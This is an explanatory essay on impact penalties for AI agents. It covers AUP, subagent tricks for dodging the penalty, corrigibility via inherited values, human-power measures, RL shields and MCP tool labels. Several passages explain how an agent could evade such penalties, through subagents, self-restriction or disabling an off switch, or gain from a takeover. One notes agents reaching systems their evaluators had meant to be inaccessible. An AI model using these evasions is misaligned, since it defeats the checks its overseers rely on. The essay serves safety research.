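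Three further changes followed. Turner removed the immediate reward from the comparison, so that the agent can collect reward as long as its future prospects don't improve. (Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, noted that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.) Turner also stopped counting losses, because a gentle plan often has to pass up chances to do better on R. Finally, he divided the penalty by how much the agent loses if it waits one step. He expected a very capable agent to have high attainable values whatever it did, so that even a takeover might change them only slightly. The result is

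λ · max(E[V_R(sₐ)] − E[V_R(s_∅)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

where sₐ is the state after the action and s_∅ the state after waiting. If the denominator is zero because waiting is optimal, the agent waits.

Suppose a robot is two moves from a target worth 1, with γ = 0.9. The attainable value is 1 after a move forward and 0.9 after waiting. The denominator is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the penalty is λ · 0.1/0.09, or 1.11λ. The last move has no penalty, because no value is left to attain afterwards. Every earlier move towards the target has the same penalty, 1.11λ. With λ = 0.1, the robot walks to a target up to seven moves away, but not to one that is eight moves away.

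The formula behaves differently when the agent could also seize control. In the earlier paperclip example, with 1,000 steps left, starting a paperclip and waiting both left 44,950 paperclips attainable, while the first step of a takeover left 45,000. Intent verification therefore blocked the paperclip and allowed the takeover. The revised penalty instead leaves starting a paperclip unpenalized and penalizes each of the takeover's 100 steps by λ. If λ is above 448, the takeover is worth less than the 200 paperclips that ordinary work could produce. The agent then makes about 180 paperclips and stops with 100 steps left, when a takeover is no longer useful and ordinary work becomes the best plan again. Ordinary work has no penalty in this example only because the action set contains a far more effective option.

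Turner tested the formula on the Correction gridworld, where one-step AUP had disabled the off switch at weights up to 1. The revised agent disabled it only at weights up to 0.125. He also thought the choice of null action would matter less, and that a random action would work as long as it did not systematically help the agent with R. He left open whether the formula would encourage mild behaviour in richer environments.

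Krakovna did not think the revision was an improvement. She argued that a penalty tied to the task reward would either stop the agent or leave it to maximize R, depending on the weight. The corridor example fits this argument, but the paperclip example does not. She also described an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Shah questioned whether the idea was coherent, since working towards something over time usually means becoming more able to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but may not increase the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether repairing broken machines or finding better steel would count as increasing capacity, and Turner said he would return to these questions.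 He conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, and that the approach was wildly unsuitable for problems like SafeLife.

Armstrong replied that a subagent could still evade the revised penalty, and Turner printed the reply with the proposal. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent that will maximize R. It programs the subagent in advance to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work at once if construction finishes a turn late. With N = 10, the subagent begins to maximize R at turn 11 either way. Building and pausing are equally good for R at every turn, so the numerator and the penalty are both zero. After construction, the agent takes null actions. Turner credited ofer with finding this problem first, and it has the same structure as the delaying device.

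The timing must keep the denominator above zero. If building the subagent were the best plan, pausing would be just as good, and Turner's rule would make the agent wait. Armstrong assumes only that building is close to the best plan, so a slightly better plan remains available.

He later restated the underlying problem without subagents. If an agent can restrict its own future actions however it likes, it can redefine the attainable values that the penalty uses. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do this. He listed the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems, but did not think it doomed AUP. He said that critics had announced fatal problems before, and that these had usually turned out to be fixable design choices. This problem had remained after all his other improvements, which he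 took as some evidence that it was harder.

### Making subagents inherit the penalty

A more recent paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026), sets out a mathematical design for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent's action set explicitly includes "spawn", which starts a new agent with a given program. Every spawned agent must inherit the original's five values, in strict order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task.

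If the subagent in Armstrong's straight corridor inherited an AUP penalty on its own abilities, it would receive a penalty of 0.47 beside the red button, and the agent would gain nothing by sending it. The same would be true of any further subagent. The agent also has to wait for human approval before it acts, so a person could refuse to let it create a subagent.

Nayebi's low-impact term compares the expected value of several functions of the next state with their expected value had the agent done nothing for that step. Unlike ordinary AUP, it does not search over the agent's own future actions. One suggested function is the chance that the agent could soon be switched off, calculated by assuming that the agent stays passive while the rest of the world does whatever makes shutdown most likely. Giving up the ability to turn would not lower such a penalty. As with other measures that leave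 out this search, the agent may not be penalized for gaining an ability until it uses it. The term also uses the stepwise baseline, under which Armstrong found that a subagent evades every measure, so the protection against subagents has to come from the inheritance rule.

That rule applies to agents created through "spawn". Armstrong's robot built its subagent from loose parts, with the same arm movements it would use for any other object, so a designer would have to recognize what it was building before applying the rule. Nayebi proves a related limit for agents whose values an attacker has overwritten. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A check is feasible over a fixed number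 of steps, but a subagent can be programmed to behave well for a fixed number of steps, as Armstrong's was for two.

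## Measuring other people's options instead of the agent's

A subagent can evade AUP because the penalty measures what one machine can do. But the penalty is meant to protect people, so a designer could try to measure what people can still achieve, using their action sets instead of the agent's.

Turner considered measuring other people's options when he first defined AUP. He thought that measuring what humanity could attain would be complicated, and that using the agent's own attainable utility gave better behaviour. He therefore treated the agent's ability to achieve goals as roughly equal to ours. He later defended this by arguing that an agent does serious harm mainly by gaining power over people. If its power barely changes, people should keep their options, even if the agent doesn't know who they are or what they want.

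The approximation fails when the agent can reverse a change that the people affected can't. Suppose a robot and a nurse each stand two steps from a storeroom, and the robot puts a 300-kilogram crate in front of the door. The robot would need one extra step to move the crate, and the nurse can't move it. With γ = 0.9, the value of reaching the storeroom falls from 0.81 to 0.73 for the robot and from 0.81 to 0 for the nurse. If this is the only auxiliary goal, AUP's penalty is 0.08, about a tenth of what the nurse loses. Without discounting, the penalty is zero. The penalty can also overstate the effect on people, for example when a robot without hands knocks a pen off a desk and can't pick it up, although anyone in the room could.

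Switching to the nurse's action set means taking the maximum over her actions. But what she can reach also depends on what the robot does, so the calculation requires predicting the robot's behaviour. If she knew the robot would move the crate whenever she asked, she would lose little more than the robot does.

### Keeping later tasks possible

The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, starts from what people may want next. Side effects matter, on this view, because people may later give the agent another task in the same place. A broken vase rules out any later task of putting flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward

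r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ\*(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ\*(s) is the best expected score on that task from state s. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step. The weight β sets how much future tasks count. If returning to the starting state were the only future task, the formula would reward reversibility.

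This reward made the agent take the dish off the belt in the Sushi environment. Suppose a person will eat a plate of food at the next step unless the agent keeps it away, and two future tasks are equally likely, one whose goal is for the food to be uneaten and one whose goal is for it to be eaten. With γ = 0.9, the average value of the two tasks is 0.95 while the food is uneaten and 0.5 afterwards, because eating it can't be undone. If β = 1, always keeping the food away earns a total of 0.95, while letting the person eat earns 0.545. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as any case where, without a task reward, some policy earns more than the default policy.

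The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because a future task counts only if its goal can also be reached from the baseline state. Once the person has eaten in the baseline, the agent gains nothing by saving the food. With this baseline, keeping the food away earns 0.5, less than the 0.545 for leaving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this reward than the default policy.

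The maximum inside Vᵢ\* still runs over the agent's own actions, because the agent will perform the later tasks. The blocked storeroom therefore still counts as a small loss, which is reasonable if the nurse will always send the robot to fetch things, but not if she goes herself or the robot is switched off. The designer has to supply the agent's actions, a distribution over tasks and a default policy, but needs no model of what people can do.

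If the assumed action set is too narrow and leaves out the robot's gripper, any task that needs gripping has a value of zero both before and after an action, so the robot can make those tasks impossible without losing any reward. A set that is too wide might include mending vases, which the robot can't do. Breaking a vase would then seem to lose only the time needed to mend it.

### Adding other people's expected returns

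Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, let the values belong to others, who may have different abilities from the agent. In their basic version, the agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others use the world it leaves behind. When the agent's last action a takes it from state s to a final state s′, it receives

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

At earlier steps the agent receives only the first term, its own reward r₁ multiplied by α₁. Each V is a value function that someone else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" set how much the agent's own reward (α₁) and other people's returns (α₂) count.

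This objective rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. To make it closer to an impact penalty, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. Another version uses only the lowest V(s′) among the others. In one illustration, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for several others. If the objective uses the average V(s′), the agent leaves the doll near most of them. If it uses the lowest, the agent moves the doll closer to whoever is furthest away. If only losses count, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

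The main tests used a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had only one key. When the agents worked one after the other and α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive α₂ it returned the key, and with a larger α₂ it also brought wood and a hammer for the second agent, although leaving the wood reduced its own reward by 12. The two agents' combined reward was highest at an intermediate value of α₂.

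In another test, both agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed policy. The first agent received α₂ times the second agent's rewards as they occurred, with α₁ = 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key after using it |
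| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, which is why the threshold is 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second gains 8, and the total stays at −58.

The formula doesn't mention other people's actions, but each value function depends on them. Suppose the designer wrongly assumed that the second agent could force the factory door but would get 5 less reward by doing so. Losing the key would then seem to lower the second agent's value by 5 instead of 90, and the first agent would return the key only if α₂ was above 0.2. If the designer wrongly assumed that the second agent couldn't use the factory at all, the first agent would never have a reason to return the key.

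The designer must therefore know, or at least assign probabilities to, how well others will do in each state, which depends on their goals, abilities and likely behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues suggest gathering this information through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave open how to build a realistic distribution. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent that expects a bad result for others may avoid ever finishing.

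### Learning other people's values from the agent's own experience

An agent could instead estimate other people's values by imagining itself in their position. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) did this by projecting the agent's own rewards onto others, which works only if they want similar things. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used many random goals instead, as AUP does. From its own experience, their agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each of N random reward functions. It then calculates an empathy reward

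R_emp = (1/N) Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)]

where s_other is the state seen from the other person's position. The agent also receives a penalty for reducing its own Q-values compared with doing nothing.

The test environment is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent can move in four directions, smash all the vats next to it, or do nothing. Its only task is to reach a goal square. In a layout where saving the person required a detour, an agent with the side-effect penalty alone saved nobody, and adding the empathy reward raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. In a layout with an empty vat in the way, the agent left 99.2% of vats whole with both the penalty and the empathy reward, but only 0.7% with the empathy reward alone.

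These results depend on the agent being similar to the person. Tong and colleagues designed the environment so that the agent also stays trapped for the rest of the episode if it enters a vat, which lets it share the person's experience. In the blocked storeroom, the method would put the robot in the nurse's position but keep the robot's strength. It would find that moving the crate takes one step, and would underestimate her loss as AUP does. Similarly, a robot that could climb out of a vat would never have been stuck in one, so the method might give it no reason to rescue a child who couldn't climb out.

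The method requires information about where people are, but not about what they want. It also assumes that they can do what the agent can, so the action set includes actions that a weaker person cannot take and omits actions that require skills the agent lacks.

### Counting the goals that people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model people's actions directly. Their robot has no task of its own. It tries to increase people's power, which the paper measures in bits as

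W_h(s) = log₂ X_h(s), where X_h(s) = Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

Here V_h(s, g) is the probability that person h will reach goal g from state s, with later success discounted. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is outdoors. If someone can choose between four goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one, X_h is 4 and the person has 2 bits of power. The exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. The robot's reward in each state combines everyone's power:

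U(s) = −(Σ_h X_h(s)^(−ξ))^η

Higher values of ξ give more protection to the people with the least power, and η above 1 discourages the robot from trading power at one time for power at another. The robot maximizes the discounted total only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always, in case the measure leaves out something important.

The robot needs everyone's action set, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one, but it does not need to know anyone's actual goals. The behaviour model includes habits, expectations about other people, and how often a person chooses badly.

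Because the measure allows for mistakes, giving someone more actions can reduce their power, whereas extra actions never lower an attainable value under AUP. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks from a menu of k options, where each option achieves a different goal. The number that gives the person the most power is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β now measures how reliably the person picks the intended option. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and gives the person 1.1 bits. Two options give 0.6 bits. Fifty give −0.2 bits, less than the 0 bits of having only one option, because the person would choose correctly only 13% of the time.

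A wrong action set leads to different mistakes when measuring other people's options. If the model assumes that everyone can climb stairs, removing a ramp seems to take no options away from a wheelchair user. If the model omits someone's ability to ride a bicycle, the robot can block the cycle path without reducing that person's measured power.

In a small gridworld test, a person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and the person's goal could be any open square. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that the method can help when the model is correct, but the test had only one person and no conflicting interests.

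### Whether this solves the subagent problem

If the measure tracks people's options, a robot gains nothing by removing its own legs or blocking its own turns. Building a subagent doesn't hide harm to people either, because a subagent standing in a doorway still reduces the options of the people behind it. The stepwise baseline would still need inaction rollouts to count this reduction.

The subagent might promise to step aside whenever somebody tries to use the door. Under AUP, such promises let a subagent hide the robot's growing power. Here, the promise would preserve an option that people need, provided that the subagent keeps the promise and people know about it. But a measure that searches for the best human policy would count the option as preserved even if nobody knew about the promise. Suppose the subagent locks the door and will open it to anyone who types a certain twelve-digit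 code. The best policy includes typing the code, so the measured loss is a few steps. Someone who has to guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt. Heitzig and Potham's measure uses predicted behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour, so it would register nearly the whole loss, but only if the behaviour model correctly represents what people know.

Measuring people's options also doesn't limit the robot's own power unless that power is expected to reduce those options. A subagent that gathers resources but is predicted never to use them against anyone would not lower the score. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot doing research might gain more power than the people it helps, because only the robot would understand some of the results.

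In their analysis of off switches, the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people who rely on the robot would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. A designer could add AUP's penalty for disabling an off switch to a measure of human power, but a subagent could then evade that penalty.

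### Who counts, and for how much

To measure people's options, the agent has to tell people from machines. AUP avoids this problem because it tracks only the agent itself. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, acknowledge that identifying who counts as human is likely to cause trouble in very large settings. Their revised formula for everyone's power at a given moment shows how. It is

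P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s))

where I_h is one person's power in bits. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 1 bit each. Their combined power is 0. If the system stops classifying one of them as human, the score rises to 1 bit, although nobody has gained an option. The authors assume a fixed list of people, which prevents this, but a system that has to recognize people for itself would have to get the list right. A sum of other agents' returns, as in *Be Considerate*, has the opposite weakness. If machines counted, the agent could raise the total by building some whose goals were easy to satisfy.

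Even with a correct list, helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They measured the bystander's influence by how much information its next three actions carried about the resulting state, and compared this with its influence in the same world when the assistant acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds.

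Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Those that inferred the user's goal and helped with it reduced the bystander's influence in 96% of worlds, while those that maximized the user's influence did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. However, the random assistant is an awkward baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant counted as disempowering because it didn't move the box, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

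The researchers then trained assistants to maximize the sum of both people's influence. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's influence rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues add that using this objective requires knowing every bystander's action set, which may be unrealistic in a crowd, and that there is no ground truth for how to weight the people involved.

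Different weights can make the agent restrict one person for another's benefit. In an example from *Be Considerate*, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 each time another agent crosses. When the first agent gives the second agent's losses a weight of 1, it walks around the garden but lets the third agent cross. When the weight is 10, preventing that crossing is worth 200 to the first agent, so it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, and the third agent has to take the longer path. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also set the weights so that the agent deliberately harms people.

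Heitzig and Potham apply the same rule to everyone, but the designer still has to choose ξ. Suppose several people have two options each, and the robot could take one option away from one of them to give the others more. With ξ = 1, no gain for a single other person can justify the loss, but two others can justify it if each ends up with more than four options. With ξ = 3, at least eight others would have to gain that much.

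## Checking the assumed actions against the real ones

A wrong list of abilities distorts an impact measure, whether the abilities are a nurse's or the robot's own. Three lists of the robot's actions can differ. Its physical actions are everything it could do if nothing stopped it. Its permitted actions are the physical actions that rules, software or a supervisor don't block. Its assumed actions are those the penalty calculation searches over to compute attainable values.

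In an invented example, an office robot stands at a desk with a key card and a letter on it. A colleague will collect the card at the next step unless the robot takes it first. The robot can wait, take the card or shred the letter. If it has the card, it can also open the archive with an action called "swipe". Its two auxiliary goals are to be inside the archive and to have a readable copy of the letter. Each goal is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it within a few steps and 0 otherwise. The penalty for an action is the average change in these values compared with waiting.

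The designer's list contains two mistakes. It leaves out "swipe", because nobody thought of the robot using a card. It also includes "reprint", which is left over from an earlier model that scanned every page before shredding it. This model does not scan pages.

| Action | Correct list | "Swipe" missing | "Reprint" wrongly added | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the card | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
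| Shred the letter | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If the assumed action set omits "swipe", the archive seems out of reach whether or not the robot has the card, so the calculation misses a gain in ability. If the set includes "reprint", the letter seems recoverable, so an irreversible loss looks harmless. If the set contains both mistakes, the robot can gain that ability or cause that loss without penalty.

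A mistake in the list can also make the penalty too high, for example if the list includes "swipe" but the card reader is broken.

### Removing unsafe actions

Designers often narrow the permitted actions on purpose. One way is to use a shield, which stops a learning agent from carrying out actions that a prior analysis has classed as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-shield, also called action masking, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice before it takes effect.

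*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that guarantee safety during both training and use. These methods all rely on a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the designers' method has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Every verified action must be safe, but some safe actions may not be verified.

With masking, the agent's probabilities for the remaining actions are scaled up so that they still add up to 1:

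π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s)

where the sum runs over the verified actions. If a robot would go north with probability 0.5, go east with 0.3 and wait with 0.2, and the mask removes north, the other two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. Action replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a random verified action or for the output of a failsafe controller, which is a simple program that keeps the system safe. Action projection picks the verified action closest to the one the agent wanted.

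Computing a shield requires looking more than one step ahead. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone flying between buildings in a southwest wind. The algorithm first marks every state in which the drone has hit a building. It then marks each state from which the wind could force the drone into a marked state whatever the drone does, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. The shield allows only actions that keep the drone out of the marked states, so it may forbid a move several steps before any collision.

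### What the proof covers

The proof in Krasowski and colleagues is by induction. The system starts in a state with at least one verified action, and a verified action can lead only to safe states that also have a verified action. The agent therefore always has a safe action available.

The proof needs a model that covers all of the real system's possible behavior that matters for safety. The model can be simpler than reality if it allows for a wider range of outcomes. The agent must also observe its state within known error bounds, so an autonomous car would need a verified perception system as well as a verified controller.

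Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The agents with safety functions never violated the safety requirements, while the ordinary agents still did after training had converged. Action replacement gave the highest average reward. The tests drew random disturbances from the same bounded range that the safety calculation assumed, so the results do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

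A shield also protects only against the harms in its specification. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield with no rule about vases would let the box-moving robot break the vase, even with a valid proof that the robot never hits a person.

When designers accept a small risk, the guarantee becomes harder to state. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action or one that has a 10% chance of disaster, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. The shield allows any action after which the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit. An agent that survives the risky action meets this condition again at the next step, so it can take that action all four times, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or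 about 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields that keep the total risk within the limit, but finds that no such shield can also be as permissive as possible.

Other recent work reduces the need for a complete model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a model, including the model's uncertainty, and guarantees safety with a stated level of confidence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train the agent to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. These methods can improve estimates of what the listed actions do, but they do not find actions missing from the list.

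Using a simulator can avoid a mismatch between the assumed and real actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the shield's model from a gridworld's code, so the two share one action list and users don't have to write or inspect the model. For a physical robot, someone still has to write the list and check it.

### Full set or permitted set

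If a shield blocks some of an agent's actions, the designer has to decide whether the penalty should still count them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) formally describes an environment with a shield as a decision problem with its own states and actions. The designer can therefore calculate attainable values with or without the shield, so either choice is mathematically possible.

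Suppose the office robot can now both swipe the card and reprint the letter, but its rules forbid both actions.

| Action | Penalty with all physical actions | Penalty with permitted actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Take the card | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shred the letter | 0 | 1/2 |

A penalty computed over the full action set misses the loss of the letter, because that set includes a repair that the robot will never carry out. If the set includes only permitted actions, the penalty misses the robot's new ability to enter the archive, which would matter if the rule failed or somebody removed it.

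This suggests calculating gains with the full action set and losses with the permitted set. Both actions would then receive a penalty of 1/2. A gain in ability is dangerous mainly if the agent escapes its restrictions, so the calculation of gains should include the actions that the restrictions block. A loss is tolerable only if the agent will be allowed to repair it, so the calculation of losses should leave those actions out.

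Using the full set for gains penalizes a robot for approaching a forbidden room, even if it only plans to walk down the corridor past it. With γ = 0.9, the room has an attainable value of 0.59 from five steps away and 0.66 from four, so the robot is penalized by 0.07 for getting one step closer. The designer could multiply such gains by the probability that the restriction fails, but would have to estimate that probability.

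The permitted set gives the agent another way to reduce its measured ability. If the shield blocks southward moves in one part of a building, a robot might go there to make a goal in the south seem unattainable, much as Armstrong's robot blocked its own turns. This does not work if the penalty uses the full set to calculate gains, because the robot can still physically move south. Intent verification also requires choosing between the two sets, since including a forbidden takeover can make ordinary work fail the test.

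A designer who is unsure of the real action set might calculate the penalty for the shortest and longest plausible lists of actions and use the larger result. This can underestimate the penalty, because in the paint example the penalty for entering the closet was highest with a list of medium length.

A safer limit combines the two lists within one comparison. Let V_S be a goal's value with the shortest list and V_L its value with the longest. If the real set contains the first list and lies within the second, the real change in value is at most

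max(V_L(b) − V_S(s′), V_L(s′) − V_S(b))

This gives entering the closet a penalty of 1/2, equal to the highest value in the earlier table. But even a harmless action now receives a penalty of 1/4, because the robot might or might not be able to paint the square. The more uncertain the designer is about the robot's abilities, the less the penalty distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.

### What masking does to a learned penalty

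Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning for masked agents that calculates the target for an action's value using only the verified actions in the next state. If the designer also uses this rule for the auxiliary goals, the penalty depends on the permitted set. Including all actions in the calculation is not enough by itself to make the penalty depend on the full set, because a learned penalty reflects only what the agent has tried, and the mask keeps it from trying "swipe".

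When a post-shield replaces a blocked action, the agent can learn the wrong value for that action. Suppose the robot chooses "swipe" and the post-shield makes it wait. One common training method records the outcome under the action the robot chose, so the robot learns that swiping has the same effect as waiting. Another records it under the action the robot carried out, so the robot learns nothing about swiping. Calculating the full-set penalty therefore requires a model of the blocked actions, or a simulator in which the agent can try them safely.

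A shield may also block the null action, which is often a control signal of zero, as Krasowski and colleagues note. On a winding road, a shield would replace that signal with steering or braking. A penalty that still used the outcome of a zero signal as its baseline would compare the outcome of the car's action with a crash that the shield would prevent.

The shield's failsafe controller may be a better baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found it difficult to define a safe default policy without referring to the task, but a shield's safety specification doesn't depend on the task. But the controller is safe only as that specification defines safety. For example, a car that brakes to a halt may satisfy a rule against collisions while blocking an ambulance.

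### When an action can be a program

A gridworld agent has a short list of moves, but an agent built on a language model can write text, call software tools and combine their results. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, train models in a simulated office with 18 tools. There are 18⁶, or about 34 million, possible sequences of six tool calls, even before counting the different inputs each tool accepts, and every possible email is a different action.

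Some agents can also run code. Kovalenko and Redchych mention CodeAct, a 2024 system in which a model acts by writing Python programs. The assumed list may then include "run code" as one item, but that item covers everything a program could do with the available files, accounts and network connections. Checking it once also treats a whole program as a single coarse action, so a temporary gain in ability may go unnoticed.

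A program can also keep running after the agent stops acting, so a code tool may let an agent build the kind of subagent Armstrong described.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed evaluations in which AI agents reached external computer systems that the evaluators had meant to make inaccessible. Neither company was testing an impact penalty, but the agents took actions that the evaluators had assumed were unavailable to them.

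Designers can keep the list manageable by limiting how tools combine. Kovalenko and Redchych let their models submit several calls at once, but a later call can only copy part of an earlier result, not compute with it. This keeps each program simple enough for software to work out which calls depend on each other and which are unnecessary. But the models can't use loops or arithmetic, as they could in Python.

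### Permissions and labels

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software. A server offers tools, each with a name, description and input format. A host application runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. The server can also label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with the outside world.

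These labels could help a designer build the assumed action set, but they do not enforce anything. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that hosts must not trust a label unless they trust the server it came from. A "destructive" label protects the user only if the host responds by asking for confirmation. The server can also ask, but only if the host supports such requests. If the host doesn't, the standard doesn't specify whether the server should proceed without confirmation. The paper does not count a flag that the model can set itself as confirmation, because the decision has to come from outside the model.

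Other designs give the labels more detail or enforce them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes three modes for business software. A "read" tool has no side effects, a "write" tool changes things within the caller's own area, and a "commit" tool has irreversible or wider effects and always requires a preview. Each tool has a risk level, a permission policy and a field showing whether it needs approval. Kovalenko and Redchych describe Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. These systems narrow the set of permitted actions without calculating what the agent could do later.

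Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 randomly chosen servers and found that 58.8% had none. In an earlier sample of hand-picked servers, the figure was 41.5%. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so a penalty based on the labels would penalize many harmless tools as if their effects were permanent.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools without calling any of them. In this larger sample, only 26% of tools had no label, but 45% came from a single publisher that filled in every field. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47.2%. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value for the "destructive" label, which has no meaning for a read-only tool.

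Even accurate MCP labels would leave out much of what a penalty needs, including which action reverses a tool's effect and the conditions under which that reversal works. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the assumed set contained a general "cancel booking" action, the flight would look as reversible as the hotel.

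Successfully reversing an action may not undo its consequences. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. A goal that concerns only the offer would show no loss after the withdrawal, even though the supplier may already have spent money.

A tool's description can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of them. To reduce bias from the wording of the question, they asked the model separately whether the description and code agreed and whether they conflicted, and checked further when the answers differed.

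Two of the error types that Shi and colleagues define match the mistakes in the office example. A tool described as searching local files may also search cloud storage, which is like leaving out "swipe". Another may be described as searching both but search only local files, which is like listing "reprint". Errors of the second kind were especially common. Shi and colleagues also count undeclared side effects, such as a file search that changes who can access the folder. An agent that relied on the description would not predict that change.

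### Training agents to use the labels

Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether small language models could learn to act according to the effects of their tools. They divided tools into four types. A "pure" tool only computes a result, a "read" tool checks the current state, a "write" tool makes a change the agent can later correct, and a "destructive" tool makes a change the agent can't take back. Sending an email counts as destructive because someone may already have read it.

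The models had to ask the user before any destructive action, avoid repeating actions such as payments, and read information before changing it. A program checked these rules by replaying each run in the simulated world. Because it had access to that whole world, the program could also check directly for side effects, and it failed any run that changed something outside the task.

Before training, the main model, Qwen3-4B, took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took none. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested several versions on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training.

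| Training | Office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Correct examples with effect labels and varied tool names | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Correct examples, including cases where no tool fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then comparisons with mistakes | 99.4% | 67.1% | 5 |

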